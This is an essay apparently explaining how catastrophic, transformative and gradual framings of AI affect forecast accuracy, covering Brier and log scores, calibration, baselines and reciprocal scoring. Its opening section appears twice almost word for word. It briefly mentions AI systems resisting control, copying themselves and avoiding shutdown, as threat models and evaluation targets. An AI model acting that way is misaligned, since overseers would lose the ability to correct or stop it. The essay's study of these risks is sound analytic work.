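# How Framing AI's Impact as Catastrophe, Transformation or Gradual Change Affects Forecast Accuracy

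## The three framings and what each one predicts

People who forecast AI's effect on society usually start from a framing, a general picture of what AI is and how it will matter. Some picture a possible catastrophe, some a rapid transformation of the economy and science, and some a powerful technology that spreads over decades, as electricity did. The framing shapes which questions forecasters ask and which evidence they count, so it might also affect how often their forecasts come true.

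*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts two estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, puts it below 1%. Nobody can usefully wait for the outcome to see who was right, so evidence about accuracy has to come from smaller questions with known answers. It is uncertain how far a good record on those questions carries over to forecasts of existential catastrophe.

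### Three starting pictures

People who hold the catastrophic framing mainly ask whether AI will cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, say they know that smarter-than-human AI is "lethally dangerous" but decline to say when it will arrive in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe the danger as an easy call and the date as a hard one. Similarly, Leo Szilard could warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 without being able to predict that the first test was six years away.

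They also point to the poor record of timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In 2021, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033. It's fair to conclude that uncertainty about the date is no reason to think it's far off, but a forecast without a date is very hard to score.

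Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) state the transformative framing in a form that is easier to prove wrong. In *AI 2027*, they predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and they give a dated scenario of how that might happen. In the scenario, progress speeds up sharply once AI systems take over AI research. The year in the title was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of things people can do). Their median dates, with half the probability on either side, were later.

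Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the gradual framing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then decide to use the products and rearrange their work around them. Each stage can only move so fast, and the last is often the slowest. The adoption lag is the delay between a technology becoming able to do something and being widely used for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

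Their later restatement makes it harder to say what the view predicts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say the core of the thesis is the causal claim that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many points at which people can shape the result. They write that anyone who accepts this claim has accepted the thesis, whatever specific impacts follow. They call the claim very weak, and I think few particular events could refute it.

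## The three framings and what each one predicts

People who forecast AI's effect on society usually start from a framing, a general picture of what AI is and how it will matter. Some picture a possible catastrophe, some a rapid transformation of the economy and science, and some a powerful technology that spreads over decades, as electricity did. The framing shapes which questions they ask and which evidence they count, so it might also affect how often their forecasts come true.

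*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares two estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, puts it below 1%. Waiting for the outcome isn't a useful way to find out who was right, so the evidence about accuracy has to come from smaller questions whose answers are already known. It is uncertain how far a good record on those questions carries over to forecasts of existential catastrophe.

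### Three starting pictures

People who hold the catastrophic framing mainly ask whether AI will cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a blunt version in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they know that smarter-than-human AI is "lethally dangerous" but decline to say when it will arrive, because they consider the danger an easy call and the date a hard one. Leo Szilard could similarly warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 without knowing that the first test was six years away.

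They also point to the poor record of timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In 2021 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. Not knowing the date is no reason to think it is distant, but a forecast without a date is very hard to score.

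Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) state the transformative framing in a form that is easier to prove wrong. In *AI 2027*, they predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and they give a dated scenario of how that might happen. In the scenario, progress speeds up sharply once AI systems take over AI research. The year in the title was the one they considered most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of things people can do). Their median dates, with half the probability on either side, were later.

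Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the gradual framing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations decide whether to use the products and reorganise their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. The adoption lag is the delay between a technology being able to do something and being widely used for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it.

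In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say the core of the thesis is a causal claim that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many points at which people can shape the result. They write that anyone who accepts this claim has accepted the thesis, whatever specific impacts follow. They call the claim very weak, and it makes their view harder to test because few particular events could refute it.

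### What to look for by 2030

Each framing still makes some events more likely than others. The catastrophic row below relies most on inference, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't name any such events.

| Framing | More likely by the end of 2030 | Less likely by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | AI systems that resist control or pursue goals nobody gave them; jumps in ability with little warning; possibly a disaster | Dependable control of the most capable systems; serious failures that people always manage to reverse |
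| Transformative | AI systems that do most or all AI research; a sharp rise in the pace of progress | Steady progress, with human researchers still the bottleneck |
| Gradual | Very high test scores alongside slow change in employment and output | AI that matches top humans at nearly everything, in wide use |

*Introducing LEAP*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but falls short of transformative impact. In the rapid one, it compresses years of research into days or weeks.

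Much of the evidence cited in this debate fits both the transformative and gradual framings. In November 2025, writers from both camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They all thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would outscore the best humans on the benchmarks (standard tests) that leading companies were reporting when the essay was published. They also agreed that they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They disagree about the size of the gap between test scores and useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

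The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. If both camps make similar forecasts for the next three years, their accuracy over that period will also be similar, which makes it hard to rank the framings by short-range accuracy.

They disagree about what the essay calls strong AGI, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. They add that their framework might still hold if strong AGI arrives more slowly.

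They have also made narrower predictions. One, which a reader quotes on their newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a first check of this in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He put one question about 2040 to two AI forecasting systems and to a superforecaster, a person selected for a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range world events. The systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and she gave 5 to 10%. The question is still open, so their agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate or that the systems can outperform humans.

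### Where the framings overlap

The three framings can overlap. *AI 2027* describes a transformation of research, and one of its two endings is a catastrophe in which companies race ahead and lose control of their systems. The gradual camp compares AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything, but disagrees with the other two about how fast the change will happen and how much control people will keep.

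Catastrophe can also be slow. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two accounts of this kind. In one, people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. In the other, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička doubts both, arguing that they trace the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the opposition that would slow it down. Whether or not this objection holds, someone can expect AI to bring slow change and a terrible result, because speed and severity are separate questions.

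Individual forecasters also mix the framings. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50% chance that AGI, once it exists, takes less than ten years to spread through society, and a 25% chance that it takes less than three. He co-wrote the best-known transformative scenario, yet he gives about even odds that adoption will take a decade or more.

### Framing, wording and belief

A framing is easy to confuse with question wording and with belief. Question wording is how someone asks a single forecasting question, including the answer format and any examples. A survey can ask for a percentage or for odds, or describe a disaster before the question, without changing the respondent's general picture of AI. Belief here means the probability a person gives to a particular event.

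Two people can agree that an AI catastrophe this century has a 5% chance and still frame AI differently. One might treat that risk as the most important fact about AI and look for signs of it in every new system, while the other treats it as one of many unlikely disasters and concentrates on forecasting wages. Similarly, the LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* grants that AI's impacts may arrive gradually, at least at first, and that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy. It still rejects their framing, because gradual arrival does not show that AI resembles past technologies.

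A scoring rule grades a belief by comparing its stated probability with the outcome. It can't grade a framing directly, so researchers have to infer how well a framing performs from the scores of the people who hold it.

### Do people really divide this way?

The best direct evidence is Field's survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs will be tools without their own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems develop a drive to preserve themselves, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

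The split correlated with familiarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the literature. The causation could just as easily run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

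The clusters are less distinct than their names suggest. Field linked two statements when their correlation reached a modest 0.25. In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of respondents, and most of them came from the fellowship that funded the survey. The data also contain no separate transformative group. The nine statements are mostly about danger and control, with little about the speed of economic change.

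In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their arguments diverged. On existential risk, current facts made up about 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, while forecasts and causal claims made up about two-thirds of those disagreements. On jobs, forecasts alone accounted for nearly half of the root disagreements, and the dispute centered on whether the history of technology, in which new jobs have replaced old ones, is still a useful guide. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the comparison relies on models' judgments about which premises conflict. Still, the results suggest that giving both sides the same facts about today's AI would not resolve their disagreement.

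Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the dispute back to history and philosophy. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who don't "skeptics", leaving aside whether AI will help or harm. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is probable. Weak skeptics dispute the transformationalists' growth curves, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead.

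The camps disagree on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, what timescale makes sense for forecasts, and whether innovation will overcome the bottlenecks that slow it. Both sides have extrapolated trends wrongly before. The historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from coal, expected the pace of progress to be rising vertically by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption in 2005 and got a ceiling of about 72%, but US use has since passed 90%.

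Fisher and Severini hold that no scientific proof can settle the three questions, which seems too strong for the third. Nobody can observe the whole future course of technology, but people can observe whether research speeds up after AI automates a good part of it, and forecasters can predict the date and size of that speedup.

### Why a better score would not prove much

If people who hold the gradual framing score better, the framing might have helped them. Or careful forecasters, who stay close to base rates on any subject, might prefer the gradual framing and would have scored well under any other. People choose a framing partly because it fits what they already believe, so the belief may come first. They also choose their questions. Forecasting next year's adoption figures is easier than forecasting the first superhuman system, so comparing the average scores of people who chose such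 different questions would mostly measure the difference in difficulty.

Random assignment would deal with the problem, and Field tried a small version. Respondents read one of four texts, ranging from a vivid forecast of near-term AGI to a news article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction, and then rated the statements again. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between texts were not significant. This result is equally consistent with framings being hard to change and with five minutes of reading being too weak a treatment to show an effect, especially with only 87 respondents left by that stage of the survey. Since none of the nine statements has a known outcome, the experiment could not have measured accuracy.

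Forecasts can also change what they describe. Jedlička uses the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to. Fisher and Severini see a similar risk in AI, where belief that AGI is inevitable drives companies and states to race for it. Conversely, if a warning frightens a government into preventing a disaster, a scorer will mark the warning as a mistake.

### Three suspected errors

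A few years without catastrophe are weak evidence for critics' suspicion that the catastrophic framing overpredicts disaster. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe between 2026 and 2100, spread evenly, the chance in the first five years is only about 0.7%. Even if the forecast is right, those years have about a 99.3% chance of passing without catastrophe. Specific, dated warnings of smaller harms are much easier to check.

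Critics of the transformative framing usually say that it predicts the right events at the wrong dates. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, three of its forecasters had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, according to the joint essay in Asterisk, those had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. But the Metaculus forecasters had moved their date 16 years in the opposite direction between 2021 and 2023, and forecasters who expect gradual change can be too late just as those who expect transformation can be too early.

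The third suspected error is failing to prepare for slow disruption. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, accuses the gradual camp of something close to this. It objects to the idea that society shouldn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate enough. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that they recommend resilience, the capacity to adapt to harms nobody foresaw. Other critics make a similar complaint about the catastrophic framing, saying that talk of extinction draws attention away from lost jobs and misinformation. Scoring rules can't grade the policy side of preparation, but a scorer can check whether forecasters put their numbers for adoption, job losses and other slow harms too low or their dates too late.

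## How forecasts made under different framings are scored and compared

A forecast can be scored only after its question resolves, meaning the outcome is known. Researchers mostly use two scoring formulas, which sometimes rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders. The formulas differ most on unlikely events, which complicates comparing framings because many forecasters give an AI catastrophe a probability of a few percent or less.

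### Brier and log scores

The Brier score is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability a forecaster gives to an event and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Lower is better on both, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives as a baseline.

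Suppose one forecaster gives an event 2% and another gives it 9%.

| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Log if it happens | Brier if it doesn't | Log if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| 9% | 0.83 | 2.41 | 0.0081 | 0.09 |

If the event happens, both forecasters get poor Brier scores, which can't go above 1. The log score separates them more. The gap is 1.50, the natural logarithm of 4.5, because the 9% forecaster gave the event 4.5 times as much probability as the other. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) counts this direct link to probability ratios as an advantage of the log score over other scores. The log score also has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gave 0% would get an infinitely bad score.

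Suppose one forecaster answers 2% and another answers 9% on many questions, and the events happen 5% of the time. The 2% forecaster gets the better average Brier score, because 2 is closer to 5 than 9 is. The 9% forecaster gets the better average log score, because 9% is too high by a factor of 1.8 while 2% is too low by a factor of 2.5. Roughly, the Brier score rewards being close in percentage points and the log score rewards being close in proportion.

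Both rules are "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives this definition and adds that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule must depend on the purpose.

I think the log score suits rare disasters better than the Brier score does. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event that happens one time in ten. The Brier score favours the 0% forecast, although anyone who relied on that forecast would make no preparations. Jewson wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score altogether. The log score is harder to use in practice because people do enter forecasts of 0% and 100%, and a single wrong one ruins an otherwise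 good record unless the scorer adjusts it.

Counting hits and misses is cruder than either. A scorer who treats every forecast below 50% as a "no" counts the 2% and 9% forecasters as equally wrong. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that such scores ignore all differences between forecasts on the same side of the threshold.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. To measure it, a scorer groups together all the forecasts that share a stated probability. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ forecasts at probability $p_k$, and a fraction $f_k$ of those events happen, then over $N$ forecasts in total

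$$\text{calibration score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,(p_k - f_k)^2$$

and zero is perfect. The Brier score is the sum of this and a second quantity, which *Proper Calibeating* (2026) calls refinement. Refinement measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group.

If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave all ten 70% has a calibration score of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21. One who gave all ten 90% has a calibration score of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.25, no better than answering 50% throughout. A third, who gave 100% to the seven that happened and 0% to the rest, scores 0 on both measures. The first forecaster is as well calibrated as the third but had no idea which events would happen. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of insight, because a forecaster can get it by sticking to the base rate.

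### Baselines

A forecaster's score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a simple method. The "no change" baseline assumes that today's value will persist, and trend extrapolation assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. Some scorers report the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on a baseline's, so a score of 0.20 against a baseline of 0.25 is a 20% improvement. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that this "skill score" isn't proper, which makes it a poor basis for paying forecasters.

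Simple forecasting methods can be hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest between experts and superforecasters. Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple baselines on the first questions to resolve. Many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

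The choice of baseline can also determine whether forecasters appear to beat it. One survey asked people to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 16 billion dollars and the outcome was 30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Many forecasters reasoned from growth of two to three times a year. Tripling the survey's starting figure of 4.7 billion gives 14.1 billion, which is less accurate than the median forecast. But that starting figure was out of date, and tripling a better one of 6.4 billion gives 19.2 billion, which is more accurate than the median forecast. The same survey asked what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The share began at about 0.4%, the median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%, so a forecast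 of no change would have been much more accurate than the median.

Neither baseline is neutral between framings. Over a single year, assuming no change in employment and output gives a forecast close to the gradual framing's, while extending a steep trend in revenue or test scores gives one close to the transformative framing's. A forecaster who beats the no-change baseline on a fast-moving question may have done so only by recognizing that the quantity was changing.

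### The pace ratio

A dated scenario such as *AI 2027* describes one sequence of events and attaches no probability to most of them, so neither scoring formula applies. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead calculates a pace ratio, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario described. If a scenario has a test score rising from 40 to 80 in a year and the score actually reaches only 70, the ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 24 months after its start would happen after 32 months.

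A scorer can also compare how long a change was forecast to take with how long it took. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, when OpenAI's valuation was 300 billion dollars, and projected that the leading company would reach 500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months instead of two, so the ratio of forecast to actual time is about a third.

The overall result depends on how the ratios are averaged. The AI Futures Project got 58 to 66% when it averaged across categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when it averaged across individual predictions, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power. It preferred the lower figures because it thought computing power shouldn't count for so much. The method also depends on events roughly following the scenario's path, which the group checks before estimating a speed. A pace ratio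 can't be used to compare *AI 2027* with a general forecast of gradual change, because the general forecast has no dated path to measure progress against.

### Who chose the questions?

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year and grades its own predictions in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

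A hit rate of 48% may show real skill even though it is below 50%, because most of the predictions were of specific events that usually don't happen within a year, such as a particular deal collapsing. But someone who knew nothing about AI and bet against every prediction would have had a higher hit rate, with 36 right out of 69, counting partial hits as failures.

Question difficulty can affect a forecaster's hit rate more than skill does. A forecaster who gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones would score 78% on a set of 80 easy and 20 hard questions, but 42% on a set of 20 easy and 80 hard, with no change in skill. The State of AI Report's results vary similarly across topics. In an analysis of its first 59 graded predictions, it scored 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics (with half credit), though it had made only four predictions about geopolitics.

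Raw hit rates are nearly useless for comparing framings, because people who hold the gradual framing can list many things that won't happen next year, and most of those predictions will come true even if the transformative framing is right about the next decade. People who expect transformation are more likely to predict that something will happen for the first time. The same caution applies to the record that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI hype, keeps of his own predictions.

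The remedy is to compare people on the same questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average Brier score on each question from a forecaster's own and divides by the spread, so forecasters gain nothing by picking easy questions. Metaculus offers a "peer score", which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives as $100 \times (\ln p - \ln g)$. Here $p$ is the forecaster's probability for what happened, and $g$ is the geometric mean of everyone else's. If the 2% and 9% forecasters were the only two people to answer, their peer scores would be about −150 and +150, where higher is better. These adjustments work only when people have answered some of the same questions.

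### What quiet years show

Even when forecasters answer the same question, the outcome may not be known for most of a century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. By the end of the project, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried half and 0.12% in the sceptical half.

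If the risk of catastrophe over 75 years is put at a round 20% or 0.1%, and is the same every year, someone who believes the higher figure would expect four years without a catastrophe with probability $0.8^{4/75}$, or 0.988. Someone who believes the lower figure would expect them with probability $0.999^{4/75}$, or 0.99995. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, is about 0.99. After four such years, a judge who began undecided would lower their confidence in the 20% figure from 50% to 49.7%.

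Even after all 75 years had passed quietly, the ratio would be only 0.80, because a person who forecasts a 20% chance of catastrophe already allows an 80% chance that none occurs. This calculation assumes that the risk is constant. If the danger will arrive only with much more capable systems, as many worried people think, the early quiet years are even weaker evidence.

A forecast of near-term catastrophe can be tested within a few years. If someone gives a 90% chance of catastrophe within five years and none occurs, the likelihood ratio relative to a near-zero forecast is about 0.10, or ten to one against the 90% forecast. The catastrophic framing also includes forecasts that will take decades to settle, so the failure of a five-year forecast doesn't refute a 75-year one.

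### Prevented disasters, missing scorers and selective memory

A forecaster whose warning helps prevent a disaster can score badly for it, but she can partly protect herself by publishing her conditional forecasts. Suppose she thinks a disaster has a 30% chance of happening if governments ignore the risk and a 5% chance if they act, and that there is a 60% chance they will act. Her overall forecast is 15%, and she can publish it with both conditional forecasts and the 60% estimate, instead of publishing only the 30%. The response to a risk affected forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute project, where three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

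But any failed warning could be excused this way, so a forecaster should get credit only if there is evidence that somebody acted and that the action made a difference. A reader commenting on one of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays explained why this is harder to show for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the risk an asteroid poses if people do nothing, but companies try to make their AI systems controllable as part of building a good product, so AI has no clear "do nothing" case.

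Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored if it happens, because nobody would be left to score them. They can be scored only if it doesn't happen, and then the best score goes to whoever gave 0%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20%, but cares only about the score, should therefore report 0%. This means the scoring rule is no longer proper, since forecasters don't get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Lesser catastrophes don't have this problem, because survivors of a disaster that killed a million people could still score the forecasts.

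People also tend to remember the forecasters who turned out right. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about one of them will get all ten correct and may seem skilled. Reliably separating skilled forecasters from lucky ones takes around 100 different questions, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters. Few people known for their views on AI have close to that many resolved forecasts. A fair comparison would select forecasters before the outcomes were known and include all of them in the results.

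### The case against existential risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor drew on several of these difficulties in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a track record, and that none of these is available for extinction caused by AI. They still listed the essay among their foundational essays in 2026.

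Past cases help only if there is a good reference class, the set of earlier cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. Car insurers have one in the accidents of similar drivers. For AI extinction, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk, but would be based on today's systems when the worry is about future ones.

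Forecasters can use theory in place of past cases when the system is simple enough. For example, scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and can use physics to estimate what size would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records can't show whether a forecaster estimates very small risks accurately. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another does the same but never reports less than 1%, and therefore greatly overstates one-in-a-million risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better on the log score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

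Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of noise. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, and the number of forecasts needed falls to roughly 100,000 under either rule, on the same assumptions. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 forecasts are enough on the log score. Exaggerated tail risks are therefore detectable in principle, but the conclusion still holds because nobody has hundreds of independent events that resemble AI extinction.

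They also suspect the published numbers are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A proper scoring rule also encourages an uncertain forecaster to report the average of her range, which can be well above the middle. If she is torn equally between 0.1% and 10%, she should report about 5%.

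### Replies

Molly Hickman, then at Metaculus and formerly at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that policymakers will act on some view of the risk anyway, and that words such as "negligible" hide that view. Numbers also let people follow a changing judgement. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still running confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February.

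The Ukraine case is good evidence that people can forecast wars a few weeks ahead, which Narayanan and Kapoor never disputed. Hickman's argument that numbers make forecasts clearer is stronger, and an error in her example supports it. She imagines someone who puts AI extinction at one in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the original extinction estimate. Nobody could have caught the inconsistency if she had written "very unlikely" each time.

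She also proposes trusting people who have been right about AI's recent progress. That is reasonable for forecasts of the next few years, but XPT participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

Other critics object to the reasoning itself. The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian thinking, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and needs no reference class. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on guesses. A reader who commented on the essay raised a stronger objection, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate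 it.

### Substitutes for waiting

Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, provided the question has a clear answer. Such intermediate questions are most useful when the answer would change people's minds about the larger risk. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 1% chance and gives some warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. She might say she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 3.4% if the sign appeared and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. In 2030, anyone can check whether the sign appeared, and so whether she should raise or lower her estimate.

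Good questions of this kind are hard to find. Participants in the 2023 project found that one of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic. Questions about near-term economic effects, which dominate the public argument between the transformative and gradual camps, did not seem strong for this purpose.

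A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if some policy is in place. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) warn against treating such forecasts as estimates of the policy's effect. A forecaster might predict more COVID deaths with a mask mandate than without one, even if she is sure masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when deaths are high. Forecasts of AI catastrophe under strict regulation would have the same problem if governments regulate after a scare. Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters to imagine that a government adopts the policy at once, with everything else unchanged. This isolates the policy's effect, but usually produces a question that nobody can resolve.

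In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and pays each person according to how close her forecast comes to the other group's median. If she expects the others to work hard and aim for the truth, her best strategy is to do the same. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that the truth is then the natural point for everyone to converge on.

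If forecasters all expect each other to answer zero without thinking, they can score as well by answering zero as by all making an effort. Karger and colleagues show in a simple model that one forecaster known to be diligent is enough to rule out such lazy solutions, provided that everyone who makes the effort expects to reach the same answer. Forecasters might also collude, or ignore private information that the other group won't have. Organisers can reduce these risks with anonymity and larger teams.

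Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID cases, less than four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned participants to be told that prizes would depend on accuracy, on closeness to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel (reciprocal scoring), or on chance. On a scale where lower is better, median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the chance group. Accuracy scoring had a small but statistically significant advantage on a measure that used each person's whole range of estimates. Reciprocal scoring therefore works about as well as ordinary scoring when plenty of evidence is available and the outcome will be known within weeks.

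Their second study is closer to the hard case, and it shows that two skilled groups can agree with each other and both be far too low. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters ranked 13 American COVID policies by the number of lives they would save, and the rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' combined median for American COVID deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

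In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still think the approach is worth pursuing, even if it improves forecasts only one to five years ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that reciprocal scoring doesn't provide a reference class or a way to detect inflated tail risks. They add that forecasters can now start from the published XPT medians and adjust them slightly, which would produce agreement without new evidence.

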